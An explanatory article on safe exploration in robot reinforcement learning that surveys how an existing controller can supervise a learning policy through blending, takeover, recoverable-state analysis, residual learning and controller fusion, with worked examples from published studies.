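# Safe exploration in robot learning with an existing controller as supervisor

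## Why a learning robot needs a supervisor

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without doing serious damage. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A bad attempt in a video game does no harm, but a robot that learns to walk by trial and error will fall, and a fall can damage its gears or injure a bystander.

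Many robots already have a working controller, and one way to make learning safer is to use it as a supervisor. The supervisor drives the robot, or shares the driving, while the new policy (the learner) is still weak, and control passes to the learner as it improves. The supervisor need not be optimal. In *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (Rosenstein and Barto, 2002), a simulated ship has to reach a goal through a water current. Its supervisor steers straight for the goal and arrives every time, but takes 1,111 seconds, while the best possible route takes about 537. This room for improvement is one reason to train a replacement. Another is that conditions can change. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (Zhang, Balkcom and Li, 2019) gives the example of a drone that meets shifting winds or picks up an unsteady load, which its hand-designed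 controller did not allow for.

### How a robot learns from reward

At each time step, a robot's controller reads the robot's state, $s_t$ (joint angles, speeds, perhaps a camera image), and sends a command, $a_t$, to the motors. The robot then enters a new state, $s_{t+1}$, which depends on the old state, the command and chance. *Biped Dynamic Walking Using Reinforcement Learning* (Benbrahim and Franklin, 1997) describes a two-legged robot whose command is a list of six target angles, one for each motorised leg joint. A policy is any rule that turns states into commands, such as a few lines of hand-written feedback law or a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable weights.

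After each step the learner also receives a reward, $r_t$, a single number that the designer has defined: so much for forward progress, say, minus something for energy. The return is the sum of the rewards from that moment on,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the return, averaged over chance, goes up. It needs no accurate model of the robot's mechanics, which is its main attraction. The drawback is that a reward carries very little information. Rosenstein (2003), in *Learning to Exploit Dynamics for Robot Motor Coordination*, compares the situation to a child learning to throw a ball to a parent. The child sees whether the ball arrived but not what to change about the throw. The parent can supply that second kind of feedback,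 and so can a supervisor.

A policy that always sends the same command in the same state provides no evidence about whether a different command would have been better. Learning algorithms therefore add exploration noise to each command, in the form of a random number usually drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The algorithm shifts the policy toward the noisy command if the result is better than predicted, and away from it if the result is worse. The noise usually shrinks as training goes on.

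Those expectations have to come from somewhere, and in many methods they come from a critic. An actor-critic method splits the learner in two. The actor is the policy itself. The critic is a learned estimate of the return to expect, either from a state, $V(s)$, or from a particular command in that state, $Q(s,a)$. After each step the algorithm compares the critic's old estimate with what actually came in:

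$$\text{error} = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the critic put the present state at 10, the step earned a reward of 1, and the critic puts the new state at 12. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $1 + 10.8 - 10 = 1.8$. Things went better than expected, so the algorithm raises $V(s)$ and moves the actor toward the command it has just tried. This only works once the critic is roughly right. At the start of training its estimates are as arbitrary as the actor's commands.

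Robot data are expensive, so many algorithms reuse them. A replay buffer stores each step as a record of the state, the command, the reward and the next state, and the training routine draws random batches from it again and again. The records may come from an older version of the actor, or from a different controller altogether. To see why this can work, look at the value toward which the algorithm pulls the critic's estimate for one record:

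$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

with $\pi$ the policy in training. The reward and the next state are facts about the robot, whichever controller sent the command. Only the last term refers to a policy, and the algorithm can compute it for the current one without moving the robot at all. Researchers call this off-policy learning. It matters a great deal here, because in the early trials most of the commands come from the supervisor. It also has a weak spot: for commands that no controller has tried, the critic's estimate is extrapolation.

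### What goes wrong on hardware

A new neural network typically starts with random weights, so its commands are unrelated to what the robot needs, and exploration adds noise to them. Benbrahim and Franklin found that large random commands could throw their biped out of balance, so they smoothed the signal at each joint and had the controller issue small changes instead of new positions. Such measures help with robots that are harmless when they move gently, but they don't work for every robot. Zhang and colleagues point out that weaker commands may not make a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) safer, since it needs the right thrust at every moment to stay in the air.

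The early phase of poor performance also lasts a long time. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated lunar lander, a standard deep-learning algorithm without a supervisor had not landed successfully once in 340 attempts. Benbrahim and Franklin's simulated biped learned to walk in about five hours, but they estimated that the same run would take more than fifteen on the real robot, which has to be restarted after each fall. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) judge traditional exploration techniques to be of little use for dangerous tasks. This is because random noise is as likely to cause movement toward the edge of a table as away from it.

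Training a robot only in simulation, where it is easy to reset after a fall, may not prepare it to walk unsupervised. Benbrahim and Franklin trained a simulated biped after adjusting the simulator to match the hardware as closely as they could. It reached 80 seconds of walking, at which point they stopped the run. The real biped, using only networks from the simulator, walked for less than 3 seconds on average before falling when no one helped it. The simulated training was still useful, since the joint movements were of the right kind and the robot walked reasonably well when a person intervened when it leaned far.

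That example involves only one robot and a simulator that ran on a 486 PC. Simulators are much better now, and a gap that large would probably surprise people today, but some gap remains. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) still accounts for it with a bound on how far the robot's real next state may lie from the simulator's prediction. The paper uses simulation to produce a cautious policy, which then serves as the supervisor while learning continues on the real system.

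A network can start by learning from recorded demonstrations, copying the commands that a person or a controller gave in each recorded state. But the recordings cover only the states that a competent demonstrator visits. The copy is never exact, and its small errors carry the robot into states outside the recordings, where its commands are unreliable. DAgger, an imitation algorithm, addresses this by running the copy, asking the expert for the right command in the states it reached, and adding the answers to the training data. This still requires letting the half-trained copy control the robot, and Zhang and colleagues note that the result cannot be better than the expert. Adding reinforcement learning to the demonstrations removes that limit but brings back exploration. Zhang and colleagues criticize an earlier method of this kind by Hester and colleagues, which generally improved quickly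 but sometimes behaved in unexpected ways that could end in catastrophic failure.

Simulation and demonstrations are used before a trial begins, but a supervisor that runs live on the robot can intervene during the trial if the learner is about to tip the robot over.

### What "safe" means

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as the pursuit of high return in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" means the definition includes methods that are safe only in deployment, such as one that crashes a hundred drones while learning to fly flawlessly. Safe exploration concerns safety during training, and even there researchers use "safe" in at least three senses.

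The simplest way to measure safety during training is to count failures. Researchers define what a failure is, run the training and report how many occurred. Zhang and colleagues do this with a simulated lander, counting an attempt as a crash if its total reward falls below zero. A count is easy to understand, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next run.

A cost budget is more formal. Its usual setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the control loop in mathematical form: states, commands, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and command. The constrained version adds a cost, $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and a budget $d$. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

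$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over chance when $\pi$ drives the robot. With cost and reward kept apart, as Wendl and colleagues stress, the learner cannot make up for harmful behaviour with a higher score. In its basic form the constraint applies to the final policy. Wendl and colleagues demand more: the policy in use must stay within the budget in every training episode. They prove that their method achieves this with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number. The proof assumes a supervisor that itself meets the budget, and dynamics that are smooth to a known degree.

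The strictest sense is a ban. The designer marks a set of states $F$ as forbidden and requires that

$$\Pr(s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For a biped, $F$ could be every lean beyond 36 degrees, the angle at which Benbrahim and Franklin's simulator signalled a failure. Here a good trial cannot compensate for a bad one. Such guarantees can require strong assumptions. Wendl and colleagues object that one earlier method, MASE, relies on an emergency stop that must be available in every state. A drone in flight has no such stop.

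A method can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the trial, and the budget is 0.1. Without discounting, a policy that crashes in one trial out of ten is within budget, yet it crashes about 100 times over 1,000 training trials. Discounting loosens the constraint further: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the sum. A 99 percent guarantee against forbidden states, if it applies to each trial separately, allows about ten violations in the same 1,000 trials. Conversely, if the cost measures joint wear, a robot that stamps its feet at every step may exceed its budget without coming near a forbidden state. A training run with no failures may also be the result of luck.

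### Where the idea came from

Rosenstein and Barto trace the combination of actor-critic learning with a teacher's corrections to two independent sources, Clouse and Utgoff's *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992) and Benbrahim and Franklin's work on the biped. In the biped work, the teacher also had to keep a real robot from falling.

In the biped, a central controller generated the walking pattern. Benbrahim and Franklin added what they called guardians, each responsible for one constraint: posture, body height, step height or energy use. The guardians for step height and energy only issued penalties. When the body leaned more than 9 degrees, or its height was off by more than 2 centimetres, the robot received the average of the central controller's command and the command from the posture or height guardian. The networks from the simulator could not keep the real robot upright,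 so Benbrahim and Franklin added a crude posture controller that moved the hips once the lean passed 18 degrees. They describe such controllers as serving "both as safeguards and as teachers", because the central controller learned from the corrections. The robot learned to walk in about three hours of walking time, but it kept falling while it learned, and the falls took up roughly another three hours.

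The guardians never became fully redundant. During one five-hour learning run (apparently the simulated one, judging by its length), the posture guardian intervened almost constantly at first and still about 15 percent of the time after most of the learning was done. Benbrahim and Franklin did not expect that figure to reach zero, because that would mean the robot could walk without reacting to disturbances at all.

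Rosenstein wrote in 2003 that this line of work had received almost no attention. His thesis describes several ways a supervisor can influence a learner: it can add reward for behaviour that is roughly right, suggest commands to try, or send commands to the robot itself. Only the last of these keeps a bad command from reaching the motors, and he and Barto built a general scheme around it. Their 2002 report left open who sets the balance of control. It could be the learner, when it needs help, the supervisor, when the learner's behaviour looks doubtful, or a human operator who switches between the two. Their 2004 paper, *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, moved from a simulated ship to robot arms, including a real one. The supervisor was by then an ordinary stable controller that brings the arm to its goal by an inefficient path, and the learner both copied it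 and improved on it.

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2019. They used neural networks for both actor and critic, a replay buffer, and a supervisor whose share of control shrinks as scores improve. They ran all of their experiments in simulation.

Later work shares control in two basic ways. In blending, the robot receives a weighted average of both commands at every step,

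$$a = k\,a_S + (1-k)\,a_L,$$

where $a_S$ is the supervisor's command, $a_L$ the learner's, and $k$ the supervisor weight, which starts at or near 1 (supervisor alone) and falls toward 0 (learner alone). Zhang and colleagues use $k$ in this sense; in Rosenstein and Barto's papers the same letter stands for the learner's share. If the supervisor's command is to turn a joint by +4 degrees, the learner's is −8, and $k$ is 0.75, the joint turns by +1. In takeover there is no averaging. The learner drives until a trigger fires, and the supervisor's command then replaces the learner's entirely. The trigger is a test that runs at every step; in Wendl and colleagues' method it fires when the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, reaches the budget. Either way, the robot follows a composite policy, made up of supervisor and learner together. Benbrahim and Franklin's guardians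 were a bit of each: a trigger decided when they came in, and from then on the robot received an average.

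## What the supervisor must be able to do

Blending and takeover both rely on a supervisor that already works, but a controller can "work" in three ways. It can do the task well and score highly. It can be safe when it drives alone from the normal starting position, where it rarely or never fails. And it can rescue the robot from a state the learner has led it into.

A controller can have one of these abilities without the others. Rosenstein and Barto's ship supervisor reached its goal every time but took about twice as long as necessary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, describes a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that overrides the learned policy near the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. The routine can prevent a crash even though it could not complete a task such as delivering a parcel.

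Safe exploration depends on the supervisor's ability to rescue the robot from unfamiliar states. The learner will eventually reach such states, because it would have little to discover if it visited only those the supervisor normally visits. The supervisor's good record in the states it normally visits is weak evidence that it can rescue the robot from others.

### Recoverable states

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall and the supervisor can brake at 2 m/s². To stop from speed $v$ with deceleration $b$, after a delay $\tau$ before the brakes act, it needs a distance of

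$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau.$$

Without delay, the robot needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s and 2.25 m from 3 m/s. A delay of 0.2 seconds raises these distances to 1.4 m and 2.85 m.

Suppose a supervisor never drives faster than 2 m/s and brakes when the wall is 1.5 m away. Without delay, it stops half a metre from the wall, so a thousand test drives would produce no collisions. But if the learner reaches the 1.5 m mark at 3 m/s and the supervisor takes over there, the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s with the brakes fully on.

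A recoverable state is one from which the supervisor, acting alone, can still avoid failure. At 3 m/s, the recoverable positions for this supervisor are those more than 2.25 m from the wall. Whether a state is recoverable depends on the supervisor as well as the vehicle. A gentler controller that brakes at only 1 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop from the same speed, so from 3 m away it would hit the wall even though the brakes are strong enough to stop the vehicle in time.

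Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give a formal definition. Let $\varphi_t(s)$ be the state that the robot reaches after the supervisor has driven it for $t$ seconds from state $s$. Let $F$ be the set of forbidden states, as before, and let $S_0$ be a safe resting region that the robot never leaves while the supervisor is in control. The recoverable set over a time $T$ is

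$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, s : \varphi_t(s) \notin F \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \varphi_T(s) \in S_0 \,\}.$$

For the vehicle, $S_0$ consists of all positions short of the wall at zero speed. The condition on $S_0$ makes a finite calculation sufficient. Without this condition, any vehicle that had not yet hit the wall would pass the test.

In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, the choice of resting region matters a great deal. A robot follows a line that passes an obstacle on one side, while its backup controller always heads for a line on the other side. The paper's map of this example shows many states where the robot could safely carry straight on for a while but could not safely switch to the backup manoeuvre immediately. A controller can therefore be sensible in itself and still have a small recoverable set.

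### Why a safe supervisor does not guarantee safe trials

It is tempting to argue that if the supervisor is safe, trials under its supervision must be safe too. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. When the supervisor drives alone from its usual starting states, it does not fail.
2. Before the learner causes a failure, control passes to the supervisor.
3. Once the supervisor has control, it does not fail.
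4. Therefore supervised trials do not fail.

Whether the supervisor gets control before a failure depends on how the trigger is designed. The supervisor must then avoid failing itself. Engineers can run it many times from its usual starting states, but those tests don't show that it will avoid failure after a handover, because they cover only states on its own path and the learner hands over the robot in other states.

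Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state example in which a trusted controller with a perfect record cannot prevent a crash. Runtime assurance is the aerospace term for letting a trusted controller back up an untrusted one. The states are a start, a middle and a crash. On its own, the trusted controller keeps the system at the start forever. The untrusted controller moves the system to the middle, and from there both controllers' commands lead to the crash. A trigger that looks one step ahead allows the move because the middle state is not a crash. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, since one can always put more states between the middle and the crash. Miller and colleagues attribute the same effect in physical systems to inertia and delays.

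They also show how to repair the argument. A set of states $R$ is recoverable if it contains no failures and the supervisor's command, sent from any state in $R$, leads to another state in $R$. Suppose the robot starts in $R$, and the system sends the learner's command only if the next state will also be in $R$, and otherwise sends the supervisor's. Then the robot is still in $R$ after every step, whichever controller acts, so it never fails. The proof requires a prediction of where each command leads, and it requires the supervisor's command to reach the motors unchanged, a condition that blending doesn't meet.

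*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested much the same rule in 2016 under the name "trusted policy oversight". Given a trusted policy and a model of the environment, the learner may try only actions from which the trusted policy can recover. A dive toward the ground is acceptable if there is still time to pull out. The paper also mentions a cruder alternative, bounded exploration, for cases where even the worst action within some region does limited harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another policy will have time to rescue it. The paper offers both as research directions and reports no experiments on them. It also warns that hard-coded rescues like the helicopter's work well only when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance.

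A car-racing simulation provides a more realistic case of a supervisor that is safe alone but cannot always rescue the learner. In *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024) trained a car with CHEQ, a blending method that gives the supervisor more weight when the estimates of several critics diverge. Their supervisor follows the centre line of the track at a target speed of at most 8 m/s. They trained on a single track, then tested ten trained models on ten new tracks and counted a run as a failure if the car left the track. The supervisor alone succeeded in every run. One version of CHEQ failed in 3 runs out of 100. Another, which trains twenty times as often on the data it collects, failed in 5, although an appendix gives the number as 2. Both versions drove considerably faster than the supervisor. Cramer and colleagues report that in the failures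 the method correctly registered high uncertainty and passed control to the supervisor, which could not get the car through safely.

These runs were not an entirely fair test of the supervisor. In CHEQ the learner always keeps at least a fifth of the command, so $k$ never exceeds 0.8. Cramer and colleagues had also softened the supervisor's braking, because braking hard in a fast curve when the supervisor takes over is itself risky. The braking response to each extra metre per second of speed falls to a fifth of its normal strength between 8 and 28 m/s. A supervisor with full command might have saved some of these runs. But the softened braking illustrates the same problem, since a rule that suits the supervisor's own speeds had to be changed for speeds it would never reach alone.

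A supervisor can make training much safer even if its interventions are not always safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) presents a method in which a teacher intervenes when a student gets into trouble. The proof that training is safe assumes that the interventions are safe. In experiments that broke this assumption, the guarantee no longer applied, but the method still improved training safety by three orders of magnitude over existing approaches.

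### How good at the task the supervisor should be

The supervisor's skill at the task affects how much the learner gains. Zhang and colleagues tested this with supervisors of different quality. For the lunar lander, they trained a network by ordinary reinforcement learning and saved one copy after 1,000 episodes as a weak supervisor (average score around 100) and another after 1,500 as a good one (average above 200). They then trained a new learner under each, cutting the supervisor weight by 6 percent every four episodes.

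Over 300 episodes, the weak supervisor alone crashed (scored below 0) 54 times and landed successfully (scored above 200) 30 times. The composite policy crashed 23 times and landed successfully 37 times over the same number of episodes. In the remaining episodes, 216 for the supervisor and 240 for the composite policy, the lander came down outside the target range. If the episodes were independent, the drop in crashes would be too large to explain by chance, but the seven extra successful landings could easily be chance.

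The drop probably came from the learner becoming better than the supervisor, rather than from rescues. The supervisor weight is cut by 6 percent every four episodes and is down to about 0.1 after 150 episodes, so the supervisor could hardly have rescued the lander in the second half of training. The good supervisor sometimes crashed when it flew alone, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this explains the crashes that remained under its supervision.

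They ran similar tests on three other simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and moving a two-joint arm to a target (the reacher task).

| Task and supervisor | Score that counts as solved | Supervisor alone | Composite policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, good | 200 | above 200 | mostly above 200 |
| Lunar lander, weak | 200 | about 100 | 130 to 160 after 300 episodes |
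| Pendulum, good | 950 | above 950 | 1,000 throughout |
| Pendulum, weak | 950 | about 255 | slightly better than the supervisor |
| Cheetah, nearly good enough | 4,800 | about 4,300 | 4,800 by the end |
| Reacher, weak | −3.75 | about −5 | about the same as the supervisor |

The cheetah result is the most encouraging. Its supervisor had stopped improving, even with another 10,000 rounds of training, yet the composite policy outperformed it. With the pendulum, a weak supervisor was of little use. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good supervisor keeps the pendulum almost upright, so nearly all of the learner's data come from the small region that matters. A weak one lets it swing widely, so much of the learner's training is on states that a competent policy would rarely reach. They explain the reacher result in the same way, but note that the learner matched its supervisor in 350 episodes,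 whereas the supervisor had needed more than 10,000.

This is in some tension with the need for rescue. A supervisor that holds the pendulum upright provides concentrated data, but it may not be able to catch a pendulum that the learner has knocked far off balance. None of these experiments varied the ability to rescue separately from the score, so they can't show how much each contributes.

### Estimating the recoverable states before training

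The most direct method is to put a simulated robot in some state, let the supervisor drive, and see whether it reaches a safe resting state without failing. Two numbers, distance and speed, describe the vehicle at the wall, so testing every combination of 100 values for each takes 10,000 runs. A drone's position, orientation and rates of movement make twelve numbers, so an equally fine grid would take $10^{24}$ runs, and engineers have to test a sample of states instead. If the supervisor recovers from 300 randomly chosen states without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate over states chosen the same way is below about 1 percent. But the learner will not choose its states that way, so the sample should include speeds and tilts well beyond what the supervisor produces by itself.

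Miller and colleagues say that the recoverable set is hard to compute in general. They found an exact formula only for their simplest scenario, in which one car follows another along a line. For their aircraft and multi-vehicle scenarios, the standard methods they used for comparison checked only whether the untrusted controller was about to enter a forbidden state. They report that they often found scenarios in which those methods violated safety.

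Hand-designed controllers are the easiest to analyse. The analysis usually begins at an equilibrium, a state where the robot can stay put, such as a quadcopter hovering. Around it, an engineer looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that always falls while the controller is active, so the robot cannot leave the region where the quantity is below a given level. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the regions found this way are small, and enlarges them by computing all the states from which some safe manoeuvre reaches one of them within a fixed time. Simpler controllers make the proof easier, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a linear backup controller, whose command is a weighted sum of the state variables. The paper's proof makes no assumptions about the learner, which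 can be any neural network.

Some robots need a supervisor in two parts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses one policy to bring the robot to an equilibrium and another to hold it there. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the recovery policy swings the pole upright and the equilibrium policy keeps it up. According to the paper, such equilibria may be unstable, which makes a guarantee based on them very sensitive to tiny disturbances. This is a problem for a standing biped, though not for a parked car.

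A predictive controller uses a model to plan a path to a safe resting state and revises the plan at every step. It can therefore find a way out that suits the present state, whereas a fixed feedback law has only one response. The plan also provides a way to test whether the robot can recover from a state. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) estimates how far the real robot could stray from the planned path at each moment, and accepts a state only if the path stays at least that far from danger throughout. If the plan stops the vehicle 0.3 m from the wall but the position could be off by 0.4 m, the state fails the test. The drawback is that the controller depends on its model. Kim and colleagues warn that the accuracy of the model and the quality of the backup controller determine how cautious such methods have to be.

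Policies trained in simulation can handle robots for which nobody knows how to write a good controller, and training can deliberately start them in awkward states. But a neural network doesn't come with a known safe region, so the states it can recover from have to be estimated. Wendl and colleagues estimate them with the same pessimistic cost forecast that triggers their supervisor, adding a penalty wherever their model of the robot is uncertain. The estimate can also be learned from data. Before the task policy starts training, *Recovery RL* (2020) uses previously collected data to learn which zones lead to violations. It also trains a separate recovery policy to steer back from them. *GoSafe* (2021) learns both the backup policies and the states from which to trigger them.

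Tests of learned supervisors don't always check whether the supervisor can rescue the student. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses a driving policy trained in one setting as the teacher in another. Driving alone in medium-density traffic in the new setting, the teacher had a much lower average cost and crash ratio than the untrained student. That is a useful check that the policy still works in the new setting, but an untrained network is easy to outperform, and the teacher faced only situations that its own driving led to. A test of rescue would start the teacher in situations that a half-trained student creates, such as driving too fast and too close to the car in front.

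## Blending the supervisor's command with the learner's

Tests of a supervisor's recoverable states let it drive alone. In blending, it drives alone only while $k$ is 1. Below that, every command that reaches the motors is a compromise. Rearranging the weighted average shows how far it strays from the supervisor's command:

$$a = a_S + (1-k)(a_L - a_S).$$

The blended command differs from the supervisor's by a fraction $1-k$ of the gap between the supervisor's command and the learner's. If commands run from −1 to 1, that gap is at most 2, so $k = 0.8$ keeps the blended command within 0.4 of the supervisor's.

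That limit holds only if the exploration noise is added before the averaging. In *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019) average the supervisor's command with the learner's noisy one, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.1 at $k = 0.8$. Zhang and colleagues add the noise after averaging, so all of it reaches the robot even when $k$ is 1.

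### Random choice, residual learning and fusion

Several other methods combine two controllers and are easy to confuse with blending. The simplest chooses one command at random at each step, sending the supervisor's with probability $k$ and the learner's otherwise. In the earlier example, where blending turns a joint by +1 degree, random choice turns it by +4 degrees three times out of four and by −8 degrees one time in four. The average is the same, but the robot must be able to make the −8 degree turn safely. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, object to an earlier method of this type, policy reuse, because it alternates between the learned policy, the supervisor and random commands without regard to safety.

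Random choice works where averaging the commands would be meaningless. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a person who commands "up" while the automatic controller commands "right". No single command lies halfway between these two, so the method blends the probabilities of the commands.

Residual learning keeps the supervisor at full strength and adds a learned correction:

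$$a = a_S + a_L.$$

*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) sets the last layer of the learner's network to zero, so training starts from the supervisor's own behaviour apart from exploration noise. It also delays training the correction until the critic's error has fallen below a threshold, because an actor that follows an untrained critic can make a good supervisor's behaviour worse. In one of the paper's six simulated tasks, a robot arm has to push a block to a target. Its controller was designed for a block with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and pushes the block off the table when the coefficient is 0.18. After a million simulated steps, the learned correction fixes this, while a network trained from scratch for as long doesn't touch the block.

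Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tried the idea on a real arm in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*. The arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. An ordinary controller moved the gripper to the gap, and the learned correction dealt with contact and friction, which are hard to model. When the blocks were misaligned, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with the correction and 2 of 20 without it. The paper's stability argument applies only if the learned part is neglected.

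The original residual methods assume that the supervisor always sends the same command in the same state. According to *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), a supervisor with random output makes the correction much harder to learn. The term "blending" can also mislead, because *Residual MPC* (2025) uses it in its subtitle for a sum of a predictive locomotion controller's output and a learned correction.

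The sum gives the learner much more power than the average does. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1 and the supervisor sends +0.5. Adding a correction of −1 gives −0.5, which reverses the supervisor's command. Averaging with $k = 0.8$ gives +0.2 for the same −1 from the learner. A designer who wants residual learning to be safe therefore has to limit the size of the correction separately.

The supervisor also stays active permanently, and Cramer and colleagues point out that it may counteract the learned correction as if it were a disturbance. For example, a supervisor that steers toward the centre of a track will keep pulling the car away from a faster line that the learner has found. Once a blend reaches $k = 0$, the supervisor no longer opposes the learner.

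Controller fusion starts from probability distributions. Each controller produces a bell curve over possible commands, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The method multiplies the two curves, rescales the product so that it is again a probability distribution, and draws the robot's command from it. For two Gaussians, the product is a Gaussian with

$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_L^2\,\mu_S + \sigma_S^2\,\mu_L}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_L^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_S^2\,\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_L^2}.$$

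The fused mean is a blend of the two means, with weight $k = \sigma_L^2/(\sigma_S^2+\sigma_L^2)$ on the supervisor's, so the narrower curve gets more weight. If the supervisor's curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the learner's has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8, the fused mean is $0.04/0.68$, or about 0.06, which is close to the supervisor's command. If the learner's standard deviation falls to 0.1, the fused mean is $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$.

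In Bayesian Controller Fusion, the learner's deviation comes from an ensemble of several networks trained on the same task. Suppose two of them produce curves with means of 0.2 and 1.8, each with a deviation of 0.1. The combined mean is 1, and the combined variance is each network's own variance, 0.01, plus the variance of the means, 0.64, so the combined deviation is about 0.81. Disagreement between the networks therefore shifts control to the supervisor.

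The supervisor's deviation is harder to justify. Rana and colleagues feed noisy copies of the sensor readings to the supervisor and measure how much its command varies. This measures the command's sensitivity to noise, not its quality. A supervisor that always sent the same wrong command would have a deviation of zero and take full control. To prevent this, Rana and colleagues set a minimum deviation by hand, based on how good they think the supervisor is. With a learner deviation of 0.8, a minimum of 0.1 gives the supervisor 98 percent of the command and a minimum of 0.4 gives it 80 percent, so the blend depends heavily on the designer's judgement. The derivation also treats the two curves as independent evidence about the right command, which is doubtful when the learner has trained on data that the supervisor helped to collect.

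An earlier version has an additional dial. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Controller Fusion*, raise the supervisor's curve to the power $\alpha$ and the learner's to $1-\alpha$ before multiplying, and lower $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 during training. The supervisor weight is then

$$k = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma_L^2}{\alpha\,\sigma_L^2+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_S^2}.$$

The supervisor's share of the command can differ from $\alpha$ because it also depends on the two standard deviations. With standard deviations of 0.2 for the supervisor and 0.8 for the learner, $\alpha = 0.1$ still gives the supervisor 64 percent of the command.

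When both curves are narrow and far apart, fusion will almost certainly give the robot a command that neither controller would have sent. For example, if the means are 0 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the fused curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.07.

### When both commands are safe

For a single step, the average of two safe commands is also safe if the safe commands form a convex set, meaning that any point on the straight line between two safe commands is itself safe.

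A control barrier condition produces such a set. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, use one to keep a robot arm away from obstacles. Let $\theta$ be the arm's joint angles, $\Delta\theta$ the change in them during the next step, and $h(\theta)$ the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. The condition is

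$$\nabla h(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta + \kappa(h(\theta)) \ge 0.$$

The first term is approximately the change in $h$ during the step. The second, $\kappa(h)$, is the most that $h$ may fall, and it shrinks to zero as the arm reaches the margin. For instance, if $\kappa(h) = 0.5h$ and the arm is 20 cm from the margin, it may move at most 10 cm closer in that step.

Suppose the supervisor's step $\Delta_S$ and the learner's step $\Delta_L$ both meet the condition. Multiply the first inequality by $k$, the second by $1-k$, and add them:

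$$\nabla h\cdot\big(k\Delta_S+(1-k)\Delta_L\big)+\kappa(h) \ge 0.$$

This is the same condition applied to the blended step, so the average is safe too. The same reasoning holds for each of several obstacles. The argument requires the weights to add up to 1. In residual learning they add up to 2, so two steps that each use the permitted 10 cm would together use all 20 cm.

The argument fails when the safe commands fall into separate groups, as they do when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. For example, a drone flying toward a pillar whose centre is 2.5 m ahead must turn at least 24 degrees left or right to stay at least 1 m from that centre. The supervisor turns 30 degrees left and the learner 30 degrees right. Either command alone would avoid the pillar. At $k = 0.5$, the drone flies straight into it. At $k = 0.8$, the drone turns 18 degrees left and still hits it. The supervisor's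 share of the command must reach about 90 percent for the drone to pass on the left.

Much of the work on this problem concerns a person sharing control of a vehicle or robot with an automatic controller, but the geometry is the same. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, notes that two safe trajectories can average into an unsafe one, and proves that linear blending is equivalent to multiplying two bell curves, one for the person and one for the automatic controller. Controller fusion uses this formula, so it has the same weakness. If the supervisor's heading has a deviation of 5 degrees and the learner's 10, the fused heading at the pillar is again 18 degrees left.

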